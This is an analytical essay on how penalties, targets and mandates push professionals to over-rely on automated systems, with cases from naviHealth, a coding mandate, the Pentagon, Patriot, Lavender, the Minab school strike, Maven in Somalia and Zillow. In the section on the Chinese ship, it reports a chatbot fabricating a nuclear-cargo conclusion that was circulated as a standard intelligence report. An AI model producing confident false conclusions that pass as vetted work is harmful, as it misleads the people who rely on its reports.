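A high threshold for overriding the system is sometimes correct. A ship's crew might reasonably act on a missile warning that is probably false, because ignoring a real missile would be far worse than reacting to an imaginary one. Penalties cause over-reliance when they are more lopsided than the actual harms. If both kinds of labelling error do equal harm to the headquarters, the analyst should override any label that she thinks is more than 50% likely to be wrong. If her threshold is 80%, she will also follow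 labels that she thinks are between 50% and 80% likely to be wrong.

Some employers penalise every override, even a justified one. If the penalty is a fixed amount *C*, the threshold rises to (*B* + *C*) / (*B* + *F*). When *C* is larger than *F*, the threshold exceeds 100%, so the expert will follow advice that she knows is wrong.

The model leaves out conscience, and many professionals would rather take a penalty than sign something they believe is false. It does fit Shaw and Nave's finding that participants rejected wrong advice more often when they received immediate feedback and payment for correct answers. But a wrong answer cost those participants the same whether they had followed the assistant or overruled it, so the experiment did not test the penalty for disagreeing that mandated use often adds.

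### What usage logs leave out

Suppose one analyst thinks a label has a 5% chance of being wrong and another thinks it has a 70% chance. If both reject a label only when they think that chance is above 80%, both accept this one, and their entries in the system's usage log are identical. An acceptance rate of 98% could therefore mean that staff trust the system or that they are afraid to disagree with it. A manager who introduced the system will be tempted to assume that they trust it.

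Having the expert record her judgement before she sees the advice would help to tell the two apart. If she writes "pumping station, 80% sure" and then files "munitions depot", she has given up a definite view. If she had no definite view, over-trust or ordinary uncertainty is a more likely explanation.

Her employer can't tell from her earlier judgement alone whether she is responding to pressure, because the advice may have persuaded her. After she has seen the label, her employer could also ask her in confidence how likely she thinks it is to be wrong. If she still thinks it is probably wrong and files it anyway, she is probably responding to pressure.

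Another approach is to look at what happens when managers tighten a target. If staff immediately start deferring to the system more often, while the system and their own first judgements stay the same, a sudden increase in trust is unlikely to be the reason. Either method works only if staff are confident that nobody will use their recorded disagreements against them.

### Length-of-stay targets at naviHealth

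naviHealth, a company owned by the American insurer UnitedHealth, managed rehabilitation for patients in Medicare Advantage, the private alternative to the US government's standard health insurance for older people. Its algorithm, nH Predict, predicts how long a patient will need to stay in a nursing home by comparing the patient's diagnosis, age, living situation and physical function with those of six million earlier patients.

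Ross and Herman (2023), reporters at the health news outlet STAT, obtained internal documents and interviewed former employees. They describe a two-level process. Case managers, who had clinical training, gathered the medical records, ran the algorithm and recommended whether to keep paying for a patient's care. A physician reviewer made the final decision.

In 2022 naviHealth set case managers a target of keeping patients' stays within 3% of the days that the algorithm predicted. In 2023 it narrowed the target to less than 1%. The company applied the target to each case manager's patients as a group, so if the algorithm predicted 100 days in total for ten patients, their stays could total no more than 101 days. The 2023 figure included patients who left unusually early, for example because they had to return to hospital. The 2022 document did not mention them, so the two targets may not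 be strictly comparable.

A case manager could miss such a target even if her judgement and the algorithm's predictions were both good. Suppose she handles 500 patients a year and the algorithm predicts 17 days of care for each. The prediction is right on average, but the days patients need vary around it with a standard deviation of six. If she gives every patient exactly the care they need, her total will still exceed the prediction by more than 3% in about 3% of years, and by more than 1% in about 26% of years, through chance alone. These figures are invented, but they show how a tighter target can penalise good judgement much more often.

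Former employees told Ross and Herman that they could be disciplined, and possibly fired, for missing the target. Managers challenged employees who tried to extend a stay beyond the predicted date, and asked whether those who kept trying needed retraining. One former reviewer described the job as "basically not using your clinical judgment". Amber Lynch, an occupational therapist, said naviHealth fired her for missing performance goals that included the length-of-stay target. She had also missed deadlines for filing documents, so the target may not have been the deciding factor.

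These employees do not seem to have trusted the algorithm too much. One case manager entered the details of a man in his 80s with a broken shoulder, heart failure, kidney disease and diabetes, and instantly doubted the resulting prediction of 17 days. Several former employees found nH Predict helpful for understanding what patients were likely to need, and objected only to how the company applied it.

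The target resembles the fixed cost *C* in the model, because extra days counted against a case manager whether or not the patient needed them. A premature discharge mainly harmed the patient. Appeals had some consequences for case managers, since supervisors tracked how many each one received. But Lynch had the impression that management took a high number to mean she had not explained the decision well enough.

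The pace of work added to the pressure. The sceptical case manager had 27 patients, and the number had risen to 40 during one recent week. The case manager said it was not possible to process everything correctly at that rate.

Physician reviewers could overrule the prediction, but some may not have known about the case managers' doubts. In 2021, staff complained that one reviewer kept overturning their recommendations for more care. A supervisor replied that the reviewer "isn't necessarily reading and looking at everything we're doing". A senior manager at naviHealth told STAT that the company was unaware of such complaints and trained its physicians to read all the documents in a case.

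Some of the disputed cases look clearly outside the algorithm's scope. LeadingAge, an association of nursing homes and other care providers, told a Senate inquiry about a patient whom the algorithm expected to leave after 13.2 days, although the patient had a prescription for another 16 days of intravenous medicine. A case manager could have found the prescription in the patient's file within minutes, but the target could make it risky for her to act on it.

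STAT's evidence does not show how often this happened. Most of the former employees spoke anonymously, and naviHealth had published no study of nH Predict's accuracy, so nobody outside the company could say how often following it was a mistake. UnitedHealth told STAT that naviHealth neither used the tool to deny care nor gave employees incentives to do so. It said medical directors made all adverse decisions using Medicare's criteria. The company did not dispute that the 1% target existed, but a spokesperson said it was one of several performance measures and that supervisors would look into the reasons when it was missed.

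### Where the lawsuit stands

Patients' families sued UnitedHealth in November 2023, and the dispute over the target is now part of that case. The *Complaint* (Estate of Gene B. Lokken, 2023) alleges that the company deliberately used targets to limit its employees' discretion to deviate from the algorithm. Lokken was 91 and had broken his leg and ankle. The insurer paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family then paid for nearly a year of care until he died (Potter, 2026, *No, the UnitedHealth AI-Denial Lawsuit Isn’t New. Here’s Where It Actually Stands*).

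The 90% error rate often attributed to nH Predict in news stories and social media posts is a claim from the lawsuit. Potter, a critic of the insurance industry, explains that it is the share of appealed denials that were reversed, and that only about 0.2% of patients appealed, according to the complaint. Out of 10,000 denials, that would mean 20 appeals and 18 reversals, leaving 9,980 denials untested. The patients with the strongest cases may also have been the most likely to appeal. The figure therefore doesn't measure how often denials were wrong, let alone how often the algorithm was. But if so few patients appeal, wrong denials will rarely come back to the people who issued them, which lowers *F*.

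Federal judge John Tunheim dismissed several of the claims because federal law overrides them, but he let the breach of contract claims go ahead. Those claims depend on whether UnitedHealth kept a promise in its policy documents that clinical staff and physicians would decide claims. Proving that the algorithm's predictions were inaccurate is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for the families to win.

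A magistrate judge's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, 2026) required UnitedHealth to hand over performance evaluations and records of pay and discipline for its care coordinators and medical directors, going back to November 2017. These records could show how much pressure the target put on staff in practice. UnitedHealth objected to another of the families' requests, saying it relied on the "faulty premise" that nH Predict makes coverage decisions. The judge left the question of whether it does for later in the case.

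The families' lawsuit against UnitedHealth was still open in September 2026. The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Scheduling Order* (2026) let UnitedHealth amend its defence and gave the families until 14 October to name their expert witnesses. The families' lawyers wrote in the Estate of Gene B. Lokken's *Plaintiffs Response to Motion to Amend* (2026) that they had not yet asked the court to certify the case as a class action.

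### A company that doubled its output

Technology companies have issued mandates that cover AI tools in general. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) gives two examples from 2025. At Shopify, using AI effectively became "a fundamental expectation" of every employee, and Coinbase dismissed engineers who did not adopt AI coding tools.

Orders like these require people to use a tool, but not to accept its output. An engineer can comply and still reject every bad suggestion. But if her job depends on how much she uses AI, she has a reason to use it even for tasks she knows it does badly, which gives her more output to check or repair.

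A study by He and colleagues examined the results of one such mandate. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, as measured by merged pull requests. Pull requests are proposed code changes that colleagues normally review before accepting. The researchers analysed 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

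The company reached its target in the tenth month. The average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The typical change also grew, from 35 lines to 61, so the increase did not come from developers splitting their work into smaller pieces. The share of changes that were reverts, which undo an earlier change, stayed flat or fell slightly. If developers had been accepting a lot of bad code to meet the target, their colleagues would probably have undone more of it.

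This is good evidence that a mandate doesn't have to cause a sudden drop in quality, but the conditions were favourable. Developers can often test code by running it, which is much easier than testing a prediction about a frail patient's recovery. The pressure also seems to have been fairly mild, as 36 developers were still working without AI after February 2026. Output barely changed when the order went out, but it rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and kept growing as the developer used it more.

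The order's clearest cost was in how colleagues reviewed the code.

| | Before | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Changes that a person reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Changes on which a reviewer wrote a comment | 39% | 21% |
| Changes that an automated tool reviewed | 19% | 84% |

The total number of changes more than tripled, while the number of people reviewing them grew by only half. Combined with the percentages in the table, this implies that the number of changes no person reviewed rose roughly ninefold. Nobody had told reviewers to trust AI-written code, but the order to use the tool sped up the work, so each reviewer had about twice as much to review and less time for checking.

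A flat revert rate can hide problems, because engineers can only undo faults that someone notices, and fewer people were reading the code. Engineers may also fix a fault with a new change instead of undoing the old one. Bug fixes per developer rose 2.6-fold, compared with 1.8-fold for changes of all kinds. He and colleagues could not tell whether the extra fixes dealt with old faults or with new ones in AI-written code. They found that after an AI-written change, its author was no more likely to follow up with a bug fix than with a new feature, which is mildly reassuring. They acknowledge that their measures miss undetected defects, service failures and code that will be hard to maintain, any of which could appear after the study ended.

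Reviewers elsewhere are also commenting less on code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers public code from 224 organisations that develop AI or run notable AI projects. By June 2026, reviewers were writing 36% as many comments per thousand lines on AI-assisted changes, and 46% as many on changes with no detectable AI use, as they had in early 2024, before AI coding agents were in use. The analysis did not select organisations for having mandates, so a rising volume of code may be enough to overload reviewers whether or not anyone has ordered them to use AI.

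### The Pentagon's "AI-first" strategy

In January 2026 the US Department of War, as the Department of Defense now calls itself, made the use of AI a goal for all the armed forces. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026) describes three coordinated memoranda of 9 January and a speech by Secretary Pete Hegseth on 12 January. In the main memorandum (Department of War, 2026), Hegseth directs the department to become an "AI-first" fighting force. One of its projects is to give three million military and civilian personnel access to leading AI models. Another is to develop AI agents for battle management and decision support, from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes.

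Hegseth orders people to adopt AI but does not tell any officer to accept a system's recommendation. The pressure falls on organisations. He wants the department to treat adoption rates as "decisive variables" and to judge its AI efforts by how much people use the systems and how much the systems affect missions. These measures will be the main basis for deciding which efforts get more money and which end.

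Usage is a sensible measure when people are free to stop using a system, because a poor system will lose its users and then its funding. It becomes much less informative once commanders know that their superiors are watching adoption rates. A unit that stops using a system in conditions the system can't handle will look slow to adopt AI by that measure. The measure of mission impact could correct for this, but the effect of a single recommendation on a mission is far harder to measure than how often people open the software.

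The memorandum could also leave staff less able to work without AI. Military exercises that do not "meaningfully incorporate" AI and autonomous systems will face a funding review. The review may not lead to a cut, but a commander who wants her staff to practise planning without AI now has to defend the exercise. Staff who never practise this will find it harder to take over when a system fails.

Hegseth argues that these risks are worth accepting because military AI is a race. He writes that the risks of moving too slowly "outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". He does not define alignment, so he may mean AI systems that don't do quite what their users intend, or offices that have not yet agreed on a plan. The argument has some merit, because under-reliance can also lead to deaths, and an army that rejects a good system may lose to one that uses it. The memorandum also calls for continuous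 experiments in the field, with feedback from operators within days, which could reveal a system's limits sooner than a slow procurement process would.

Other parts of the strategy would make those limits harder to learn. Hegseth wants the latest models in use within 30 days of public release, and he says officials must remove obstacles to rapid fielding in areas that include testing and certification. A new board can waive any requirement not set by statute. An officer who has learned that one model misreads river deltas may have a different model a few months later, and she will need new tests to know whether it makes the same mistake.

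## What has happened when armed forces relied on such systems?

Armed forces relied on automated recommendations in combat long before Hegseth's AI-first strategy. Investigators can often establish that a system's output was wrong and that people acted on it. Finding out why is much harder, because there is rarely a record of what each person believed before seeing the output, and much of the public information comes from anonymous officials describing secret systems.

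### Patriot batteries in Iraq

Patriot is an American missile system for shooting down aircraft and missiles. Its radar tracks an object, and its software classifies it by its speed, flight path and other details. The crew then decides whether to fire or, in automatic mode, whether to stop the system from firing.

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, Patriot batteries shot down two allied aircraft. On 23 March a battery in Kuwait destroyed a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both crew members. The software had classified the plane as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. On 2 April Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 over Iraq and killed its pilot, after the software had classified that plane as a ballistic missile.

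The crew that fired on the Tornado had about a minute to decide. The British Ministry of Defence's inquiry (2004) found that the equipment that should have identified the plane as friendly was not working and that the battery had poor communications with other units. It also found that training had taught Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

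The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Pentagon, criticised the same training in its *Report of the Defense Science Board Task Force on Patriot System Performance*. Patriot operated largely automatically, which suits a heavy missile attack because the crew has no time to examine each object. In Iraq, Patriot engaged only nine ballistic missiles, while coalition aircraft flew 41,000 sorties. The batteries may have observed friendly aircraft millions of times. If the software made a dangerous mistake only once in a million observations, two million observations would still produce two mistakes on average.

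John Hawley, an engineering psychologist who worked on Patriot for the US Army, writes in *Patriot Wars* (2017) that some people in the Army already knew about the misclassifications from tests before the war. The Army had neither solved the problem nor prepared crews to deal with it. Hawley thinks the Army trusted the technology too much and taught crews the drills for operating Patriot without the expertise they needed to question it.

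The crews relied on the software because they trusted it, as the Army had taught them to. Lack of time also made it hard to act on any doubts. But telling crews to be more sceptical could also have led to deaths. If the object had been a missile aimed at the battery, waiting might have killed the crew. The Defense Science Board judged all nine engagements with ballistic missiles successful. The crew in Kuwait needed a quick way to tell a friendly aircraft from a missile, but broken equipment and poor communications had left them without one.

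### Lavender in Gaza

The main account of Lavender, an Israeli system for identifying suspected militants, comes from six intelligence officers who spoke anonymously to the Israeli outlet +972 Magazine. *"Lavender"* (Abraham, 2024) reports that the system scored people in Gaza on how likely they were to belong to the armed wings of Hamas or Islamic Jihad, and that it marked as many as 37,000 people as suspected militants early in the war that began in October 2023.

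The officers said that staff had checked a sample of several hundred names by hand and found about 90% correct. The army then let staff adopt Lavender's lists without examining the evidence behind each name. Some officers spent about 20 seconds on each person before authorising a strike, mainly to confirm that the target was a man. *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026) repeats the magazine's description of the staff as a "rubber stamp".

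At 20 seconds each, one officer could check 37,000 names in about 206 hours. If a tenth of the names were wrong, Lavender would have marked about 3,700 people by mistake. Confirming that a target was male would catch the women among them but not the male civilians, so spending longer on the same check would have made little difference.

The error rate may not have stayed at 10%. The officers described constant pressure to produce more targets. The army could get more names by lowering the score it required, but this would add people who less closely resembled known militants. A sample checked at one threshold is weak evidence of accuracy at a lower one.

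One officer reported having more faith in a statistical system than in a soldier who had just lost a friend. Another felt he added nothing except a stamp of approval. The army had permitted officers to adopt Lavender's lists and was demanding targets, which would have pushed both of them towards accepting a name, whatever they thought of the system.

The Israeli army denied using an AI system that identifies militants or predicts whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence and said army rules require analysts to examine each target independently. Days later, The Guardian reported on a 2023 talk in which a colonel in Israeli signals intelligence described a machine-learning tool that ranks people by their similarity to known militants. The colonel also stressed that people make the decisions.

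The talk makes it hard to fully accept the denial of any such tool, but it doesn't show how officers used Lavender in this war. Nor do the army's rules, since staff under pressure can skip required checks. Six officers can credibly describe what happened around them, but outsiders can't tell how common the 20-second reviews were without the army's records.

### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war on Iran, a missile hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, in southern Iran. A preliminary US military investigation found that American forces were responsible.

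The school building had once been part of a base belonging to the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. According to The New York Times (2026), a fence put up sometime between 2013 and 2016 separated it from the base. Satellite images showed that the nearby watchtowers were gone and that the building had three public entrances, a painted sports field, and blue and pink walls. Just Security reports that the school had had an online presence for years. But the Defense Intelligence Agency still labeled the building a military target, and US Central Command (CENTCOM), the headquarters running the war, received that label.

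Reported death tolls differ. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) gives 156 civilian deaths, including 120 children, while Defense One put the total at 175. Iranian state media reported that 168 children and 14 adults had died, according to *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike* (Cohen). Iran's ambassador to the UN in Geneva told Reuters (2026) that 150 students had died. Some of these figures cover only students and others cover everyone, but that can't explain why the number of children ranges from 120 to 168.

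CENTCOM used the Maven Smart System, made by the American company Palantir. The system grew out of Project Maven, which the Pentagon began in 2017 to help analysts who had more drone video than they could watch. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* explains that the software puts satellite images, drone video, radar data and other intelligence on a single map. Computer-vision models label possible targets, and another algorithm ranks the aircraft or other weapons that could strike them. A user can then order the strike in the same program.

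Maven drew on other agencies' records, and the record for the Minab site was years out of date. An American intelligence analyst had noticed changes there in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises a Los Angeles Times report, says that this tool was not linked to the official target database. People reviewed the building several times, but nobody updated its entry. The military built the database in the 1980s. It still relies heavily on manual updates, and its automated replacement is years late.

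The entry for the building in Minab had once been correct but was out of date, like the old picture of the desert warehouse.

### A check that staff thought Maven would make

In September 2026 Bloomberg reported that investigators had found over-reliance on AI to be one of the causes of the attack on an Iranian primary school. According to 凤凰网's *五角大楼调查人员：美一系列失误致伊朗小学遭袭* (2026), a Chinese summary of the American reporting, some CENTCOM staff had expected Maven to flag outdated or inconsistent information in the basic intelligence on possible targets. A Palantir spokesperson said the company was not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying gaps in the intelligence.

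If both accounts are right, staff relied on Maven for a function it did not have. The absence of a warning was therefore no evidence that an entry was current. This is an omission error, but a more accurate version of the same software would have led to it just as easily. Staff may have been more inclined to assume that Maven compared its sources because it brought so many together. CENTCOM's version drew on 179 in 2024, according to CSIS.

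Three sources told CNN that the Pentagon's platform for developing targets contained alerts to re-verify old intelligence, but that senior officials ignored them, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). Two of the sources said commanders did so for "expediency", in a rush to provide targets at the start of the war. They said the decision contributed directly to the strike on the school.

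Bloomberg reported that some staff trusted Maven too much, while CNN reported that commanders set aside a warning because they wanted targets quickly. If CNN is right, a course on Maven's limits would not have stopped those commanders. Both accounts could be true of different people. For example, an officer further down the chain might have assumed that any target still on the list had passed the checks, without knowing that a commander had bypassed the alerts. The available reports don't show whether that happened.

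### Was AI to blame?

Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, argues that critics were wrong to blame AI for the strike. Many had done so in the days after it, partly because of reports that the military was using Claude, Anthropic's language model. Former military officials and people familiar with the campaign told him that the compound was probably a deliberate target, one that planners select in advance. It would have come from a list that people had compiled over decades and military lawyers had examined. The military mostly used AI to identify unknown or moving targets.

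On this view, more AI might have prevented the strike. Human reviewers normally recheck targets 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If they had noticed anything odd, they could have asked for computer-vision software to compare old and new satellite images. Albergotti's sources did not know whether anyone had asked. Even an ordinary internet search could have found the school, which Reuters found in Iranian business listings.

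The argument convincingly traces the mistake to people, who made the record and failed to correct it. American officials told The New York Times that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error. But the age of the mistake doesn't explain why nobody caught it before the strike, and over-reliance on Maven could have contributed to that failure. Albergotti was also writing six months before Bloomberg reported that staff had expected Maven to flag old information.

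*AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) conflicts more directly with Albergotti's account. It reports that, according to a preliminary CENTCOM assessment, the school had ended up on an AI-generated target list without adequate human supervision. If so, Maven did more than display an old list made by humans. But Klare also says that AI's role in the strike is unclear and that human error is the most likely cause. Without the investigators' report, outsiders can't tell which description of the list is right.

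Claude's part in the campaign is also disputed. The Decoder reports that Claude, working within Maven, suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day, while Albergotti says language models gave Maven quick summaries of documents. Neither account links Claude to the choice of the school.

Computer vision could also have failed as a safeguard. Air Force Times reported 2024 figures showing that Maven was about 60% accurate, compared with 84% for human analysts, and less than 30% accurate in bad conditions. A separate Air Force targeting system was right about 25% of the time in real conditions while reporting 90% confidence. An Air Force general said it had been trained on the wrong data. These figures may not apply to 2026 software, and comparing two pictures of a building is a different task. Still, reviewers would have needed to know how often the comparison missed a change before treating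 a finding of no change as proof that the site was still military.

Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He said the targeting career field had withered for two decades while the military concentrated on counterterrorism, and that as early as 2017 he could barely find people to do the work. A shortage of specialists would make it more attractive to use software that appears to do their checking, and would leave fewer people able to notice when the software hasn't done it.

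### How long would a recheck have taken?

Maven helped American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war. CSIS calls this a tenfold increase over what was possible without Maven. It also says Maven can speed up decisions without sacrificing rigour, but the gains it reports, in speed and staffing, don't show how often the targets were correct.

A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds. Spending 30 minutes rechecking each one would have taken 500 hours, a full day's work for about 63 people on eight-hour shifts. CSIS describes a series of exercises in which about 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell from the 2003 Iraq war that had more than 2,000 staff. At 30 minutes per target, a cell of 20 could not have rechecked a thousand targets in a day, even working around the clock.

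But many of the targets were ready long before the war began, so the military could have rechecked them before the day of the strikes. The same 500 hours of work would have occupied 10 or 11 people round the clock for the 48 hours before the strikes. Three people working normal weeks could have done nearly all of it over the previous month. These estimates depend on the assumed 30 minutes per check. A hard case could take days, but looking for a school with a public website and painted walls should not have taken that long.

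The pace of the first day therefore can't fully explain why nobody caught the error in Minab. Commanders could have ordered the checks earlier or started with recently verified targets. They had limited staff and may have wanted to keep the attack secret, which would have made it harder to bring in more people. Even so, finding one school among a thousand targets is worth 500 hours of work.

American targeting rules include an optional step, target vetting, in which staff check whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip this step on the first day of a new campaign. CENTCOM reviewed its targets before the war, but it is unclear whether it used target vetting.

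The Pentagon had also cut the staff who worked on preventing civilian harm. ProPublica reported that CENTCOM's team had shrunk from ten to one, and that the Pentagon later refilled "a handful" of posts to help with the Iran campaign. Nobody has shown that the staff who were cut would have examined the school's entry, but their absence left fewer people who could question a target.

Pressure on reviewers continued after the first day. Klare cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets struck by American forces in the first 38 days, or roughly one every four minutes. Rechecking each target for 30 minutes would have occupied about seven people round the clock. That would have been easier to staff than rechecks on the first day, but reviewers get less notice of targets found during the fighting. Steven Feldstein, a former State Department official, told O'Connor that operators have very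 little time to review the intelligence and that mistakes will follow.

### Changes to Maven and the missing report

After the strike, CENTCOM, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir made dozens of changes to the software. The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL*, which draws on Bloomberg's reporting, says Maven can now reassess the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building is military or civilian. The military added more publicly available information and strengthened its procedures for refreshing planned targets before a strike.

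Maven now performs some of the checks that staff had wrongly expected of it. This should help if its flags catch many outdated entries and people have time to act on them. But Maven can't correct the military's official databases, so an old error may remain there until a person changes it. The flags will also miss some errors. Staff who know that Maven checks for old intelligence have more reason than before to treat an entry without a flag as safe, and the military has not said how often an unflagged entry is wrong.

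*Palantir's New Pitch* (TIME, 2026) reports that Palantir has begun to emphasise civilian protection. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on reducing civilian harm, says in the article that AI tools seldom have features for preventing such harm because militaries rarely ask for them. In his experience, civilian deaths often come from false assumptions that nobody challenges, and a tool that copies existing procedures can repeat the same error faster. He thinks the most important step is to check the results after each operation.

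The military's review of the strike in Minab has been slow. Within a week of the strike, the first two stages of the standard damage assessment had indicated that the US was responsible, according to Cohen's sources. By early July, nobody had ordered the third stage, in which analysts, usually from the Defense Intelligence Agency, review all the relevant intelligence. A US official told CNN that a separate investigation was meant to replace that stage, but one of Cohen's sources said both could have gone ahead at once.

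The officer leading the investigation submitted a report to CENTCOM in April. CENTCOM held on to it, and the US official said the delay was needed to examine failures that went back years. Cohen's sources said that CENTCOM also restricted access to interviews with the service members involved, although these could have helped commanders avoid similar mistakes while the war continued.

Admiral Brad Cooper, who leads CENTCOM, has testified that the incident "correlated" with an American attack. President Trump said it was possible that old intelligence or a mistake by US forces had led to the strike, but he doubted that any report could be conclusive. The Pentagon had not published its findings by 26 November 2026, when O'Connor's article appeared. Reporting and satellite images strongly support the claims that the record was outdated and that US forces were responsible, but the accounts of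 ignored warnings and over-reliance on Maven still rest on what officials told journalists.

### A false report about a Chinese ship

In Minab, people acted on an old record that no AI had written, but in another incident during the Iran war, a chatbot produced the false information. CNN reported in September 2026 that the US military had nearly boarded a Chinese ship in the Middle East because of an intelligence report that AI had helped to write. The military received the intelligence report in the spring, according to Slashdot's *Fake AI Intelligence Almost Made the US Military Start a War* (2026), which quotes CNN.

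In *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*, Schuler (2026) describes how an analyst at Special Operations Command asked a chatbot about intelligence related to a Chinese ship's cargo manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and produced the false conclusion that the ship was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. The analyst then used AI to turn this conclusion into a standard intelligence report, which circulated within the military.

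Armed personnel prepared to board the ship, and military aircraft were already in the air when officials called off the operation. The officials had rechecked the underlying intelligence and found the chatbot's mistake. CNN could not establish what the ship was carrying.

The second use of AI may have done as much harm as the first. An analyst who has just questioned a chatbot knows where the answer came from and can compare it with the manifest. An officer who receives a report in the usual format sees none of that. Readers take the format as a sign that somebody followed the usual procedures, but here a program could produce the format without anyone following them. Each step also makes the report harder to check, because later readers first have to find the original intelligence.

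Jacquelyn Schneider, a researcher at Stanford's Hoover Institution and a former Air Force intelligence officer, told Keating that bad intelligence officers have always failed to question where their data came from. She said AI makes it much easier to feel confident in an assessment and harder to see what it is based on.

Keating calls the incident a textbook example of automation bias. He may be right, but he acknowledges that CNN's report doesn't describe exactly how the analyst used AI. The analyst may never have looked at the manifest, which would be automation bias, or may have looked and misread it in the same way, which would not. The officers who prepared to board the ship may not have known that AI was involved, in which case they trusted a colleague's report rather than a machine.

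The published accounts mention no order to use the chatbot or accept its answer, but they do describe weak rules. According to CNN, military and intelligence organisations use different AI systems and safety procedures, with no common standard for verifying the systems' output. An analyst could therefore follow local practice and still pass on an unchecked answer.

CNN's account relies on four anonymous sources. One said the report "almost started a war", but that is the source's judgement of what might have followed. The Pentagon and Special Operations Command Pacific did not respond to CNN, and The Straits Times' *Flawed AI-linked intel almost led US to board China ship* (2026) reported that CENTCOM had not immediately responded either. The incident does show that a person can still stop an AI error late in the process, provided someone goes back to the original evidence instead of rereading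 the report.

### Early use of Maven in Somalia

Journalists learn about AI decision aids mostly when something goes wrong, so individual incidents can't show whether the systems make strikes safer or more dangerous overall. Airwars, a British group that records civilian casualties, looked at a whole campaign instead. Its study, *Maven's dawn* (Shabibi, 2026), compares civilian harm from American operations in Somalia before and after Maven arrived in December 2017. Harm increased afterwards, and Shabibi found no evidence that Maven had reduced it.

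This weakens the claim that Maven has already proved its value in protecting civilians. But it doesn't show that Maven caused the increase, because the rules for airstrikes changed at around the same time. According to The War Horse, the Obama administration broadened the authority for airstrikes in Somalia in 2016, so that the military no longer had to prove that a target posed an immediate threat to an American. The Trump administration loosened the rules further in 2017. Either change could have led to more or riskier strikes without any help from AI.

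Civilian deaths can rise even when a new system makes each strike safer, if the military also carries out more strikes. Suppose 20 strikes in one year kill four civilians, or one for every five strikes. The next year a new system halves that rate to one for every ten, but the military carries out 60 strikes and kills six civilians.

Dividing deaths by strikes would not show whether the system contributed to the two additional deaths either. It did if the military carried out the extra 40 strikes because the system found more targets, even though it made each strike safer, but not if new rules of engagement caused the extra strikes. To find out, researchers would need to know how many strikes the military would have carried out without the system.

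The choice of Somalia could also distort the comparison. Colin Carroll, who led Maven's integration, described the country as "more of a free-for-all" than better-known American conflicts. If the military introduced new tools where its rules were already loose, the high civilian harm might be partly due to those rules rather than the tools.

Even the number of civilian deaths is uncertain. In 2020 the US military's Africa Command acknowledged only two civilian casualties from more than a decade of operations in Somalia. According to The Intercept (2020), Airwars thought the true number of deaths might be as much as 6,800% higher, or about 138. When estimates differ this much, better reporting from one region could look like a sudden rise in harm.

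Shabibi also describes one attack in Syria in which Maven's role is clearer. During the 2019 raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, Maven detected a vehicle that American personnel had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it that killed two men and badly injured a third, Barakat. He told the American broadcaster NPR that they were farm workers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim of civilian harm and never released the results of a second review.

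If Barakat's account is true, Maven correctly detected a vehicle, and the fatal mistake was to treat the people inside as a threat. Detecting a vehicle can't show whether its occupants are a threat. When software finds more vehicles, a commander has to make more of these judgements, and this case would still count as a success if only correct detections were measured.

A fairer test of Maven in Somalia would compare strikes that used it with similar strikes that did not, carried out in the same period and under the same rules. Researchers can't yet make that comparison for Somalia, Iraq or Syria, because the US military keeps secret which strikes Maven supported.

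## What has happened in companies and professional firms?

Companies can sometimes measure the results of relying on a system much more precisely than armed forces can. If a company buys a house at a price based on a computer's estimate, the later sale shows how good the estimate was. Zillow, an American property website, bought thousands of houses using such estimates, and as a listed company it had to publish its losses.

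### Zillow Offers

Zillow launched its Zestimate, an automated estimate of a home's value, in 2006. According to the AI Incident Database, which collects reports of harm involving AI, the company later used the Zestimate to help price homes it was buying itself. Under a programme called Zillow Offers, it made homeowners quick cash offers, renovated the houses and resold them. Companies in this business had made only around 5% profit on resales between 2013 and 2018, so there was little room for error.

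Zillow's Zestimate is an estimate of a home's current value, but the company needed to predict the sale price three to six months later. In a letter to shareholders quoted by WRAL TechWire, Zillow said it had set a limit of plus or minus 2 percentage points on the return per home. During the pandemic, the housing market froze for a time, and then prices rose at an unprecedented rate. Zillow acknowledged that its forecasts had been wrong in both directions.

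When a company buys houses, offers that are too high and too low don't cancel out, because owners are more likely to accept the high ones. Suppose half of a company's offers are 5% too high and half are 5% too low, and owners accept 60% of the high offers but only 20% of the low ones. Out of 100 offers, the company buys 30 houses for 5% too much and 10 for 5% too little, so it overpays by 2.5% on average. A test on all 100 houses would have shown no bias. Nobody has published an estimate of how much this effect cost Zillow, but it is one reason a model that works well on a website may not be good enough for buying houses.

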